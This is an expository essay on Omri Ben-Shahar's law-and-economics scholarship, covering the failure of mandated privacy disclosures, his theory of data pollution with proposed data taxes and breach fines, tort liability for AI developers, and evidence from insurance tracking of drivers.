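# Omri Ben-Shahar on data pollution, liability for automated systems and personalized law

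## Ben-Shahar's approach and his experiment on privacy notices

Omri Ben-Shahar is a law professor at the University of Chicago who uses economics to study how legal rules change what people and companies do. He first worked mostly on contracts, then on consumer protection and later on the law of personal data. He argues that lawmakers focus on the wrong harms, because the worst harms of data use fall on society rather than on the people whose data companies collect. He calls this problem data pollution. He also argues that privacy law blocks technologies that would save lives. Separately, he studies personalized law, in which algorithms would fit legal rules to each person.

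Ben-Shahar works in law and economics, a field that treats legal rules much as economists treat prices, as something people respond to. He earned a PhD in economics and a doctorate in law from Harvard in 1995, according to the Becker Friedman Institute, an economics institute at the University of Chicago. He taught at Tel Aviv University and the University of Michigan before moving to Chicago in 2008. He also directs Chicago's Coase-Sandor Institute for Law and Economics, according to a University of Oxford profile. From 2012 to 2023 he helped draft the American Law Institute's restatement of consumer contract law.

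The works that matter most here, drawn mainly from his own list, the University of Chicago's *Published Articles*, are these (his co-authors are also law professors):

- 2011: "The Failure of Mandated Disclosure", with Carl Schneider, followed in 2014 by their book *More Than You Wanted to Know*.
- 2012: "Outsourcing Regulation", with Kyle Logue, on how insurers restrain the risks their customers take.
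- 2016: "Simplification of Privacy Disclosures", with Adam Chilton, an experiment on privacy notices.
- 2016: "Personalizing Negligence Law", with Ariel Porat, followed in 2021 by their book *Personalized Law*.
- 2019: "Data Pollution".
- 2023: "Privacy Protection, At What Cost?", on usage-based insurance, which is car insurance priced from data on how the policyholder drives.
- Forthcoming: *Fear of Data*, a book that joins the data arguments together.

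Only the study with Chilton is an experiment. In his other work, Ben-Shahar builds a theory on an analogy with pollution, draws on other researchers' studies of drivers, and designs a legal system that no country has tried.

Ben-Shahar's new book was first called *Why Fear Data* and later *Fear of Data*. He lectured on it under the first title in 2025, and a bookseller still lists it that way, with the subtitle "What We Should Protect in the Era of Data Pollution", 224 pages and an approximate publication date of 5 January 2027. The Oxford profile and the Social Science Research Council's entry use the later title, with a subtitle about "privacy panic" leading regulation astray. Harvard University Press is publishing the book, which was not out as of early December 2026. Two chapters have circulated in draft, under the old title, at a New York University colloquium. The draft still has a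 placeholder for a figure, and its wording and numbers may change before print.

### Some terms from law and economics

An externality is a harm or benefit to people outside the transaction that causes it. For example, if someone hires a band for a loud party and the noise keeps a neighbour awake, the neighbour's lost sleep is an externality.

Tort law lets a person harmed by another sue for compensation, as when a shopper slips on a supermarket floor and claims the medical bill. Under a negligence rule, the supermarket pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, for instance by leaving a spill for an hour. Economists judge whether care was reasonable by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it prevents. Suppose an extra round of mopping costs $5 and removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10,000 injury. The mopping prevents $10 of expected harm, so a shop that skips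 it is negligent. Under strict liability, the person responsible pays however careful they were. In many American states, a dog's owner pays for a bite even if the fence was sound and the dog had never bitten anyone.

Under a Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, the government charges for an activity an amount equal to the harm it does to others. Unlike a lawsuit, the tax does not require an identifiable victim who finds it worthwhile to sue. An example would be a fee for driving into a crowded city centre, set at the value of the delay each car causes to everyone else.

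Moral hazard is the tendency of insured people to take less care because the insurer bears the loss. A traveller with full cover on a rental car will squeeze it into a parking space they would never try with their own.

### The case against mandated disclosure

Before he wrote about data pollution, Ben-Shahar spent years attacking mandated disclosure, the remedy that privacy law uses most. It requires the better-informed party to a decision to give information to the other, who then chooses. American law uses it for shares, mortgages, medical consent and consumer contracts as well as for personal data. In a summary of their book *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) on the HLS Forum on Corporate Governance and Financial Regulation, a Harvard Law School blog, Ben-Shahar and Schneider call it perhaps "the most common and least successful regulatory technique in American law". They trace it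 through the Securities Act of 1933, the Truth in Lending laws, and the statutes that followed the corporate scandals and financial crisis of the 2000s, and say that Congress responded to each failure by ordering more disclosure.

Hardly anyone reads online licence agreements or privacy policies. The best field evidence comes from Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, who tracked the browsing of more than 90,000 American households. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019) reports that, in their study, only one or two of every thousand people shopping for software opened the licence agreement. Expertise seems to help little. The team also cites a small 2004 survey of 144 computer security professionals, in which fewer than 11 percent in each region said they always read the privacy policies of websites they visited. The team found no comparable field study of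 privacy policies, but experiments pointed to similarly low rates.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider have a better explanation than laziness, which is that there are too many disclosures to read. Their book follows an imaginary person through a day spent reading every one. In *TMI?*, a review of the book, Ryan Bubb retells the episode. The protagonist pauses the morning television to read the fine print in a commercial, then reads the warning label on the toaster and the nutrition facts at breakfast. Any one of these notices might be worth a minute, so a lawmaker who considers them one at a time will approve each, although nobody has time to read them all. In the terms set out above, every new notice has an externality, since it uses up attention that could go to other notices.

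Ben-Shahar doubts that the usual remedy, shorter and clearer notices, can work, because he thinks the difficulty lies in the decision rather than the wording. He often cites the US Federal Reserve's list of what a borrower must understand to choose a mortgage, which includes indexes, margins, caps on rates and payments, and negative amortization (a loan balance that grows because the payments do not cover the interest). A short form can leave these things out, but the borrower still has to deal with them. This argument is about mortgages, though, and privacy notices might be different, since a sentence like "We will sell your answers to insurance companies" is easy to understand. It would take an experiment to find out whether sentences this simple change anything.

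### The experiment

By the mid-2010s, regulators, industry bodies and consumer groups had settled on "best practices" for privacy notices that called for clear titles, concrete examples, active language, good organisation and a readable font. Some reformers also wanted a warning box at the top listing only the terms consumers would least expect. Ben-Shahar and Chilton tested both ideas in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016).

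For Ben-Shahar's experiment, a hired market research firm ran an online survey about risky sexual behaviour. Under the cover story, respondents believed that they were helping to develop treatments for sexually transmitted diseases. Each saw one of six versions of a privacy notice. The policy was the same in all six, but the drafting ranged from following every best practice to following none. A control group saw a blank screen. Respondents were assigned to groups at random, so differences between the groups could not arise because people who like clear notices had chosen them. The University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate* describes the set-up in full.

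The policy's terms were very bad for respondents. As Chilton described it, the best-practice version told people outright that the researchers would sell their data, give it to insurance companies, not lock it up, and do whatever they wanted with it. These terms gave disclosure a good chance of changing behavior. If plain language can ever persuade people to withhold information, it should do so when the questions are about their sex lives and the notice states that their answers will be passed on.

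Ben-Shahar and Chilton tested whether better drafting changed how much people disclosed, how well they understood their rights and how satisfied they were with the policy, and found little or no effect. People who saw the clearest notice answered the intimate questions as readily as people who saw the worst one, and understood their rights no better. Chilton told the conference where the two presented the results that "people were very pleased with our policy," but the group that had looked at a blank screen was very pleased too.

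Ben-Shahar had a stake in this outcome because he had just published a book that predicted it. To address this, he and Chilton took the unusual step of sending colleagues a draft of the paper before collecting any data, then revealed the findings at the conference 11 days later. The abstract of *'Best Practices' in the Design of Privacy Disclosures* (Ben-Shahar and Chilton, 2015), which circulated in October 2015, already lists willingness to disclose personal information as the first thing to measure. Such a public commitment makes it much harder to search for a convenient outcome afterwards. It does not prevent the design itself from favouring their view, but here the extreme policy tilted the design against it.

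A second experiment presented at the same conference may help explain why the notices failed. Strahilevitz and Kugler (2016), in *Is Privacy Policy Language Irrelevant to Consumers?*, showed Americans short excerpts from the real policies of Facebook, Yahoo and Google. Some participants read explicit language, and others read vague language, including passages that judges had found too unclear to count as notice. In the experiment that the Law School describes, with 1,441 people weighted to match the census, the wording made no measurable difference, even though there was good evidence that participants had read the text closely. Many found Google's scanning of their email creepy but still believed they had agreed to it, whichever version they saw. Strahilevitz's explanation is that lawyers look at the words of a policy, while ordinary people fill in what they already assume companies may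 do. If that is right, getting people to read the notices would solve only part of the problem.

### How far the result reaches

Ben-Shahar (2017) drew a broad conclusion from the experiment in written testimony to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, saying that, according to his research, simpler privacy notices "will have no effect" on the behavior of consumers or of the firms that collect their data. The claim about firms goes beyond the evidence, because the experiment didn't include any. A firm that must describe its practices in plain words might drop the worst of them for fear of a journalist or a regulator, even if no customer reads the notice.

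The consumer half also has limits. The respondents were people willing to fill in an online survey, they thought they were contributing to medical research, and the only behaviour studied was answering questions. People may well trust a medical study when they would not trust a flashlight app. "Little or no effect" could also mean a small effect, and the Law School's account gives neither the sample size nor the size of any differences, so readers can't judge how small an effect the study could have detected. For a notice that millions of people see, a shift of one or two percentage points might be worth having.

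Joshua Mitts did find a large effect, in an experiment that Public Citizen's *Joshua Mitts Experiment on Mandatory Disclosure* summarises. Mitts first established which contract terms people did not expect. New participants then chose between two very similar providers with identical contracts, and one provider, picked at random, warned them about some of the unexpected terms in a pop-up box. Three warnings had almost no effect. Six warnings cut the number of people choosing that provider by 20 to 30 percent, and bigger discounts brought few of them back. So a warning can change people's choices if it is prominent enough and they have an alternative, whereas Ben-Shahar and Chilton's respondents had no other survey to choose. Mitts's result is good evidence that people notice warnings but rather poor evidence that warnings improve their decisions, because those who avoided the provider that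 warned them accepted the same terms from the one that didn't.

The Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy that began as a government unit, also still works on improving presentation. For the UK government's *Improving consumer comprehension*, it ran six online experiments on contract terms and privacy policies, including those of a social media platform and a price comparison site. Most of the six measure comprehension, which is a less demanding test than behaviour. Strahilevitz and Kugler's participants read closely and disliked what they read, but still believed they had consented to it.

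A more theoretical defence comes from Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*. The "privacy paradox" is the gap between how much people say they care about privacy and how freely they give their data away. Cofone, a law professor at Oxford, attributes it to people's uncertainty about what will follow from handing over a piece of data. He regards this uncertainty as a market failure that regulation should reduce, partly through transparency that lets people assess the risks. Ben-Shahar can answer that his respondents ignored a very transparent notice. But the notice told them only what the researchers would do with the data, not what would then happen to them, such as how likely an insurer was to raise their premium. Cofone's argument depends on this second kind of information, which is much harder to supply, and the experiment did not test its effect.

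Privacy notices also have readers other than the customer. Hintze argues in *In Defense of the Long Privacy Statement* that no proposed icon, label or short form has proved a satisfactory substitute for a full description of what an organisation collects and how it uses and shares the data. A regulator can compare a long statement with what the company does, even though the statement is useless to someone in a hurry. Critics of the 2014 book add that firms write fine print even when the law doesn't require it, and that many mandates exist because of what firms wrote when they were unregulated. People's failure to read is as much a problem for those private contracts, so it isn't an argument against mandates alone.

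Despite these replies, the two Chicago experiments make a persuasive case that ordinary website privacy notices are a poor way to change what readers do. They don't show how well other protections would work, such as a ban on selling health data or a default setting that keeps it private, because these don't depend on anyone reading anything. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015), in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, say that policymakers will sometimes have to "bite the bullet", decide which problems need a real regulatory response, and work out what kind would help. Ben-Shahar's own answer for personal data starts from a problem that better drafting couldn't fix. Even a notice that everyone read and understood would only help people weigh the risks to themselves, and he thinks the serious harms fall on others.

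## The theory of data pollution and its remedies

In *Data Pollution*, Ben-Shahar (2018) compares the harm that data companies do to outsiders with the smoke from a factory. He presented this draft at Stanford in October 2018, and the *Journal of Legal Analysis* published the article in 2019. It also exists in Russian as Ben-Shahar (2022), *Data Pollution*. In both the draft and the article, he argues that data can harm outsiders, that private law can't prevent this, and that lawmakers should borrow from environmental law instead. The article's opening adds another harm, personalised news that splits and polarises society. He also softens the draft's claim that earlier writers had "entirely neglected" the harm to outsiders, saying in the article that they had often ignored it.

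### Harms to outsiders

Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, obtained data on millions of Facebook users and worked on the 2016 US presidential election. Ben-Shahar points out that the users may have been happy with how they voted. If targeted lies changed the result, they harmed everyone who had to live with it, including people who had never used Facebook. He first writes that the data "may have influenced" the election, but later treats the harm as a fact. He does not estimate how many votes changed.

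The fitness app Strava is a clearer example. It published a map of its users' workouts, and clusters of joggers in the desert revealed the locations of secret American military sites. One jogger's route would have revealed little. The combined routes threatened national security more than anyone's privacy, although the soldiers on those bases were among the people at risk.

Sometimes the outsiders are specific people. A customer who sends saliva to a DNA testing company also discloses facts about siblings and cousins who did not consent. Google scanned the messages that users of other email services sent to Gmail addresses, and some of those people may have avoided Gmail because they disliked the scanning.

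Ben-Shahar also finds an externality in the way society insures people against fraud. If a thief uses a stolen credit card, federal law limits the cardholder's loss to $50. The bank or the merchant absorbs the rest and recovers it through higher fees and prices, which all customers pay, including careful ones. Customers therefore have little reason to pay extra for a shop with better security, which is a form of moral hazard.

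The theory also gives him an answer to the privacy paradox. In his view, people worry about what mass data collection does to society but not much about what it does to them, so they can complain about it and still hand over their data without contradicting themselves. He doesn't test this explanation, and some of his own evidence points the other way. In an IBM survey he cites, 85 percent of consumers said businesses should do more to protect "their data", which sounds like a worry about themselves. A simpler version of the theory is consistent with this evidence. Even someone who cares deeply about elections achieves nothing by keeping one profile out of a database of millions, just as one driver who stays at home does not clear the smog.

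### Why contracts and lawsuits fail

Ben-Shahar thinks shoppers can't pay for less data pollution as they usually can for other things they care about, mainly because neither side of the deal bears the harm to outsiders. Even when the harm would fall on the customer, the market works badly. Customers can't tell how good a company's security is until a breach, and often not even then, because several other companies hold the same details. A company with excellent security may prefer not to advertise it, since mentioning stolen data could scare customers away from the product.

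Citing research by Florencia Marotta-Wurgler, Ben-Shahar reports that adult websites and cloud storage services, whose customers would suffer personally from a leak, have stricter data protection terms. This exception is the best evidence for his account of contracts, because they seem to offer protection where the harm is private, as his theory predicts.

Tort law fits better in one respect, because the victim need not have dealt with the company, but she must still prove that the company caused her harm. Suppose thieves steal a woman's social security number from a careless retailer, and four years later someone opens a credit card in her name. Other companies may have lost the same number by then, so she can't show that the retailer's breach was more likely than not the cause, and she loses. Strict liability would not help her, because it removes only the need to prove carelessness. People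 who fell ill near factories had the same trouble tracing their disease to one factory.

A person who sues right after a data breach can complain only of a higher risk of harm. Courts have disagreed about whether that is enough, but Ben-Shahar reports that most call it too speculative. In *Reilly v. Ceridian* (2011), a federal appeals court held that even the money people spent on monitoring their accounts did not count as an actual injury. The privacy paradox also makes such harm hard to value, because courts would have to choose between what people say about their data and what they do with them. Suing over a distorted election is even harder, because no voter has a distinct loss.

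A court could award everyone in the database a small sum for the added risk. Ben-Shahar accepts that this could deter carelessness, but judges have mostly refused to make such awards. He therefore turns to public regulation, where the government can act without an identified victim.

### Limits on data, and a tax

In command-and-control regulation, a government sets direct limits, issues permits or requires particular technology in advance. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, works partly like this. A company may collect only the data it needs for a stated purpose, so a shop can record what a customer buys but not who her friends are.

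Ben-Shahar expects such limits to reduce data pollution but prevent too many beneficial uses of data. Officials who write them must predict which uses will do harm, and nobody knows what a database can reveal until someone has studied it. For example, researchers have looked for early signs of flu epidemics in records that Google kept for other reasons. Restricting only sensitive data wouldn't avoid the problem, because researchers need information on race and health to detect discrimination or track a disease through a poor neighbourhood. He also thinks officials who issue permits would refuse too many, because the public notices harms they allow more than benefits they block.

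Ben-Shahar also does not think companies could trade permits, as American power plants have traded allowances for sulphur dioxide. A law that lets one company hold location data and another hold health records is meant to keep the two apart, and a sale would bring them together. He is more favourable to rules on security technology and special limits for the largest databases.

Ben-Shahar calls a data tax, a Pigouvian tax on the collection of personal data, "perhaps the most promising" remedy. A cash purchase in a Walmart store would not be taxed because it leaves no personal record, but the same purchase on Walmart's website would be, because it comes with location, payment details and browsing history. The rate could rise with the size of the database, so that Amazon would pay more than a local bookshop for the same fact. It could also depend on how sensitive the data are and how much the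 collector needs them. For health data, a hospital would pay less than a gym, and a gym less than a social network.

Ben-Shahar would rather tax users than companies, partly for the symbolism, since in his theory users are polluters. The choice makes little economic difference, because the price adjusts whichever side pays the tax. A Facebook user with 1,000 friends would pay more than a user with 100, because the first exposes more people. Ben-Shahar also opposes Eric Posner and Glen Weyl's proposal that companies pay people for their data, which he likens to paying people to pollute.

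The tax rate is hard to set because, as Ben-Shahar admits, it may be impossible to estimate even roughly what data cost society. He falls back on a nominal tax, which would at least make companies ask whether they need all the data they keep. That is plausible for data of little value to them, but the tax would probably change users' behavior less. AT&T and Comcast have offered broadband plans without data collection at roughly double the price, a gap that a nominal tax would not close, and most customers preferred to give up their data for the lower price.

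The tax is also a poor fit for one of his best examples. He suggests a lower rate for location data than for data on race or health, but the Strava map consisted of location data. Jogging routes that look harmless individually can do harm when someone combines millions of them.

### A fine for data spills, worked through

Ben-Shahar proposes expected-harm liability for data spills, his term for leaks and thefts from company databases. The company would owe a fine equal to the probability of harm times the size of the harm, and nobody would have to prove who had suffered it.

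His draft contains the figures needed to estimate what Equifax, a credit bureau, would owe for its data breach. In 2017 the company announced that hackers had stolen the financial records of 143 million people. The US Justice Department put the average loss from identity theft at about $1,500, and he puts the chance of identity theft for someone whose social security number has leaked at "perhaps" 14 to 30 percent. Multiplying the two gives $210 to $450 per person, or between $30 billion and $64 billion in total. That is on the scale of what BP paid for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which was well over $40 billion.

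This can't be right, because Equifax alone would owe roughly two to four times the $16.8 billion that Ben-Shahar cites as an estimate of all identity fraud in the United States in a year. Timing may explain part of the gap, since thieves can use stolen data for years. But the calculation also uses the wrong percentage, the likelihood that exposed people become victims at all, and some of them would have become victims without this breach. Ben-Shahar reports elsewhere in the draft that 15 percent of people suffer identity theft at some point in their lives.

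The fine should depend on how much risk a single breach adds. Ben-Shahar calls for this measure, the "increased likelihood" of identity theft, when he discusses lawsuits, but he drops the word "increased" when he discusses the fine. If the Equifax breach raised each person's risk by one percentage point, the fine would be $15 per person, or about $2.1 billion in total.

In July 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million, and possibly up to $700 million, in a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and most of the states. That is $4 to $5 for each of the 143 million people. If each theft causes a loss of $1,500, the settlement would cover the expected harm only if the breach raised the average person's risk of theft by no more than about 0.3 percentage points. Whether Equifax paid too little therefore depends on the size of that increase,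 which cannot be determined from the 14 to 30 percent range.

The error would also be caught by another of Ben-Shahar's rules, he writes that the fines on all companies together must equal the total harm from data breaches. Regulators could take a national estimate of that harm and divide it among companies according to how many records each lost, how sensitive the records were and how poor the company's security was. No company could then owe more than the whole country had lost. But he also suggests that a company with good security should pay less, or even nothing. If blameless companies pay nothing, either the careless ones pay for harm they didn't cause or the fines fall short of the total.

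A company that would be bankrupted by a $1 billion fine has no more reason to fear a $10 billion one, so Ben-Shahar would make liability insurance compulsory. Insurers would charge careless companies more, so premiums would work much like a Pigouvian tax. Some insurers already test their clients' security by trying to break in. A fixed fine per record would suit insurers because it is easier to price than a jury verdict.

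### How well the analogy holds

Other scholars had compared data with pollution before Ben-Shahar. Dennis Hirsch drew on environmental law for ways to protect privacy. Michael Froomkin proposed notices for mass surveillance, modelled on the environmental impact statements that American law requires for some projects. Both treated the lost privacy of the people observed as the externality, whereas Ben-Shahar means harm to everyone else. He acknowledges in a footnote that James Nehf had already written in 2003 about the costs of data breaches that fall on the rest of society.

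Privacy scholars can reply that privacy is itself a social interest. Paul Schwartz argued in 1999 that democratic debate depends on it. Anita Allen, whose book *Unpopular Privacy* (2011) Ben-Shahar discusses in his draft book, calls privacy a "foundational good" that supports trust between people, and she thinks people should not always be free to give it up. Ben-Shahar dismisses harms such as damage to democratic debate as derivative, because they reach society through injured individuals. This is a weak reason to leave them out, since smog also harms society largely through individual lungs. If surveillance makes people afraid to speak, those who would have listened lose something too. Ben-Shahar has a better objection to Allen, who, he argues, does not say when privacy should give way to other important goods.

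Ronen Avraham, who reviewed the draft for Jotwell, an online journal in which law professors recommend work they admire, finds the analogy useful but imperfect. He writes that harm to a user's friends and relatives resembles second-hand smoke more than industrial pollution. He also takes the idea of users as polluters further than Ben-Shahar does. He asks why someone who clicks on a malicious link shouldn't be liable to his friends if hackers use it to lock their computers. Insurers could pay the damages and give ordinary users technical help.

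Ben-Shahar lists several ways in which data differ from industrial pollution. Nobody can clean up a data spill, because copying data costs nothing, but this strengthens the case for prevention. A bigger difficulty is that data also benefit outsiders. He answers that companies can usually sell the benefits but don't have to pay for the harms. Yet much of his later work is about large benefits that society fails to obtain. If he is right about those, some data should be subsidized rather than taxed, and he acknowledges in the article that a subsidy might sometimes make sense.

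The most serious problem is that social harm has no price. The fine works best for identity theft, because regulators can estimate its cost. But identity theft is also where the pollution analogy is weakest, since the harm starts with individual victims and becomes social mainly because banks and merchants spread the loss. Regulators have no estimate for a distorted election, the harm that best fits the theory, so the tax has no firm basis there.

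### From data to AI

In a note introducing the draft chapters of his book, Ben-Shahar extends the theory to algorithmic discrimination, fake content, political polarisation and the effect of social media on young people. He argues that privacy law can't deal with these problems because it protects individuals rather than their surroundings. A person can control every use of her own data and still live in a polarised country. But a regulator who wanted to tax polarisation would have to put a monetary value on the damage to public debate.

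Ben-Shahar thinks privacy law can make discrimination worse. An algorithm without data on race can still use substitutes for it, such as where someone lives. To remove the influence of these substitutes, a developer needs racial data during training, and can then leave race out when the system makes decisions. Rules that keep such data from developers make this harder. His example is a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned because it was biased against women. The tool had learned to imitate Amazon's human recruiters, so in his view it revealed an existing bias. He wants regulators to treat discrimination as a pollutant, by measuring it and reducing it at the source.

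The two chapters include a long attack on precaution, the policy of holding back a new technology because something might go badly wrong. They do not discuss catastrophic risk from AI, and Ben-Shahar's argument does not easily extend to dangers without a track record because it relies on technologies whose benefits people have already observed.

Ben-Shahar does leave one role for tort law. He writes that courts could hold platforms liable if they design applications that injure their users. This is consistent with his doubts about data spills, because an injured user knows whose product she was using. Many current lawsuits over AI are of this kind. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists several, including *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother blames a chatbot for her son's suicide. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let most of her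 claims go ahead. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, which began in California the same year, a teenager's parents make a similar claim about ChatGPT. It is hard to prove what caused a suicide, but these families can at least name the company and may have a record of the conversations, whereas victims of identity theft often have no such record and can't tell which company was responsible.

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, defends negligence as the main basis for suing the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models behind chatbots and many other products. He does so partly because, he argues, negligence accounts better than other liability rules for the benefits a risky activity brings to outsiders, which is close to Ben-Shahar's own concerns.

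He would change negligence law in two ways. Developers would be liable for financial and emotional injuries when a model behaves much like a human wrongdoer. And if a model did something that would be a crime for a person, such as emptying a stranger's bank account, the victim could go before a jury without further proof that the developer had been careless. This would help people who know which model harmed them, but it would do little for victims of a data breach, who struggle to show which company's carelessness caused their loss.

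Ramakrishnan doesn't think lawsuits are enough either. Developers who fear being sued have a reason not to investigate the dangers of their own models or publish what they find, and society relies heavily on them for that knowledge. He wants government bodies or independent experts to check developers' work in advance. The same problem would affect Ben-Shahar's fines, because a company that owed money for every stolen record would rather not discover a theft. Compulsory insurance would only partly solve this, because an insurer has good reason to look for weaknesses before a breach but as much reason as its client to keep quiet afterwards.

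## Evidence from tracked drivers, and liability for self-driving cars

Ben-Shahar's hope that insurers would make data companies more careful comes from "Outsourcing Regulation" (2012), where he and Kyle Logue argue that private insurers can do much of a safety regulator's work, sometimes better than the government. Car insurance is a good test of this argument because insurers can now track how people drive.

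### Insurers as regulators

An insurer that pays for crashes has a reason to prevent them, even though being insured can make drivers less careful (moral hazard). The insurer can charge risky customers more, monitor what they do and advise them. A fire insurer might inspect a warehouse, recommend sprinklers and cut the premium once the owner installs them. A government inspector could demand the same sprinklers, but the insurer knows from its claims how much they save, and it loses money if its estimate is wrong.

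This works only where the insurer can observe behaviour cheaply and gains by improving it. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue in "The Limits of Regulation by Insurance" that scholars have greatly exaggerated how much insurers can do.

Traditional car insurance supports the sceptics. Ben-Shahar explains in *Exploring the Resistance to Data Technology*, a draft of his 2023 article, that American insurers have long set premiums using facts such as age, sex, marital status and credit score. These predict accidents on average, but nobody can improve them by driving well. A 28-year-old man gets a discount when he marries, even if his driving does not change.

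### How insurers score driving

Progressive, an American insurer, launched its Snapshot tracker in 2008. The customer plugs a small device into the car, and it records braking, acceleration, cornering, mileage and the time of day. Other insurers use sensors already in the car or the customer's phone, which can also detect texting. Progressive defines a hard brake as a loss of at least 8 miles per hour in one second. Drivers who braked hard more than eight times in 500 miles were 73 percent more likely to have an accident, according to figures cited in *Welfare Implications of Proprietary Data Collection* (Reimers and Shiller, 2018).

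The insurer combines these measurements into a score and bases a discount on it. In *Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking*, Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu (2017) studied a large American insurer that gave customers up to 10 percent off for enrolling. The device beeped whenever they braked hard. After at most 26 weeks they returned it and received a permanent discount of up to 25 percent, with an average of 12 percent. Tesla recalculates some customers' premiums every month. Unlike drivers who have already earned a permanent discount, these customers always have a reason to keep their scores up.

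Ben-Shahar also thinks tracking is fairer. He reports that people with poor credit pay 122 percent more for car insurance than people with the best credit, and he expects driving data to replace such factors. But the insurer in Soleymanian and colleagues' study only subtracted a tracking discount from a traditional premium. It used credit history to calculate that premium where the state allowed it, so in those states a careful driver with bad credit still started from a higher price.

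### What the three studies found

Ben-Shahar relies mainly on three studies, which measure different things: fatal accidents, insurance claims and hard braking.

Five insurers introduced tracking in different states in different years, so Reimers and Shiller could compare the number of vehicles in fatal accidents before and after each introduction, using federal records from 1994 to 2014. Each additional insurer offering tracking was associated with a fall of about 1.6 percent. By 2014 the average state had 2.88 such insurers, which implies a total fall of 4.61 percent. Surveys suggested that 9 percent of drivers had enrolled. If those drivers accounted for the whole fall, their own fatal accidents must have dropped by 4.61 ÷ 9, or 51 percent. Ben-Shahar repeats this calculation from Reimers and Shiller, who call it back-of-the-envelope.

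They also looked at where each car was registered, not just where it crashed, because better lighting on Alabama's roads might reduce accidents in Alabama but wouldn't help Alabama drivers in Texas. They still found a fall in accidents in the first few years after tracking arrived.

But the 51 percent figure is very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 1.6 percent estimate runs from roughly zero to 3.3 percent. At the top of that range, enrolled drivers would have cut their fatal accidents by more than 100 percent, which is impossible. The enrolment figure is also in doubt. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, cite an estimate that tracking had less than 4 percent of the market in 2014. If so, fatal accidents could hardly have fallen by 4.61 percent even if enrolled drivers had had none. Jin and Vasserman add that, for the insurer they studied, Reimers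 and Shiller's starting dates were up to four years too early in some states.

Jin and Vasserman's own study is the strongest of the three. It used one insurer's records on more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016. The million includes customers who refused tracking, although Ben-Shahar writes that all of them had enrolled, and only about 10 to 20 percent completed the programme. The insurer tracked new customers once, during their first six months. Jin and Vasserman compared tracked customers' liability claims during and after tracking, and used untracked customers to adjust for any change that would have happened anyway. Claims were 23 percent lower during tracking. Because the device was in use for only 142 days on average, they estimate that a full six months of tracking would have cut claims by about 30 percent.

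This design separates changed behaviour from selection, the possibility that careful people are more likely to sign up. Changed behaviour explained 64 percent of the difference in claims between tracked and untracked drivers, and selection explained most of the rest. Ben-Shahar overstates the result when he summarises it as incentives rather than selection.

Soleymanian and colleagues had daily records for about 40,000 customers who accepted tracking, out of a group of 135,000 in 15 states. They compared each driver's later driving with that driver's first week in the programme. After six months, hard braking had fallen by an average of 21 percent, while mileage had not changed. About 35 percent of the drivers left before the six months were up, many of them just after learning their discount. Comparing drivers with themselves keeps these departures from producing the result by changing the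 mix of drivers.

Ben-Shahar describes this as a comparison of participants with non-participants, but the insurer had no braking data for people without the device. The study therefore can't rule out other causes, such as the season. It could also understate the effect, because drivers may have become more careful as soon as they plugged in the device. Drivers improved more in states with "no-fault" insurance, where premiums are usually higher and a percentage discount is worth more, which suggests that money mattered.

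### The estimate of 12,000 lives

Ben-Shahar concludes from these studies that tracking cuts fatal accidents by about 30 percent. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, so he calculates that tracking every car would save 12,000 lives a year. He wants the law to require tracking, as it requires seatbelts and airbags.

The estimate assumes that people forced into tracking would respond as volunteers did. Ben-Shahar concedes that volunteers may be unrepresentative but thinks this makes his estimate cautious. If enrolled drivers were already safe, they caused fewer than 9 percent of fatal accidents, so they must have improved by more than 51 percent to produce the observed fall. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only to the people who enrolled. Others may refuse tracking because they don't want to change how they drive, or can't. Jin and Vasserman say that their 30 percent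 is probably larger than the effect on the average driver, and they decline to predict what would happen if many more people took part.

The effect would also have to last. In Jin and Vasserman's data, claims rose again once tracking stopped, and Reimers and Shiller found no clear reduction in accidents more than three years after an insurer introduced tracking. Both results suggest that drivers made an effort while they were tracked but did not form better habits. Permanent tracking might keep them careful, but the insurers in these studies mostly tracked people for a few months, so the studies can't show whether drivers would start to ignore a tracker after five years.

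The last assumption is that deaths fall in proportion to claims and hard braking. Most claims follow minor collisions, while about three in ten American road deaths involve a drunk driver, who may not respond to the prospect of a higher premium. Ben-Shahar estimates the effect on deaths by assuming, without giving evidence, that half of the 21 percent fall in hard braking came from lower speeds. He then applies an OECD rule of thumb that a 5 percent cut in average speed reduces deaths by 20 percent, but Soleymanian and colleagues did not measure average speed. Their data also show that hard braking is only a rough guide to safety. Women braked hard more often than men, 5.6 times a day against 3.6 in the first week, yet the insurer gave women better overall scores.

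A more cautious calculation still gives about 4,700 lives saved a year. Ben-Shahar reports that 22 percent of policyholders had usage-based insurance in 2022, so 78 percent did not. The calculation assumes that permanent tracking would work half as well on that 78 percent as on Jin and Vasserman's volunteers, and that deaths would fall as much as claims. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the effect on people who don't want to be tracked.

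A Swedish field experiment that Ben-Shahar describes gives some further support. Researchers paid drivers to accept tracking and deducted money from some of them for each speeding violation. Violations fell by 64 percent among drivers who faced deductions and by 15 percent among tracked drivers who did not. So there is good evidence that monitoring combined with financial incentives can change how volunteers drive. That evidence supports letting insurers offer tracking much more strongly than it supports requiring drivers to accept it.

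### California and New York

California bans the kind of tracking that Ben-Shahar favours. Under Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, insurers must base premiums mainly on a driver's safety record, annual mileage and years of experience. The state's regulations let insurers use a device to verify mileage, but not to record how or where people drive. In 2019 Ricardo Lara, the state's insurance commissioner, called the system "antiquated" and seemed ready to change it. In 2022, after Elon Musk asked California to let Tesla use its cars' data, Lara refused, citing privacy and fair rates.

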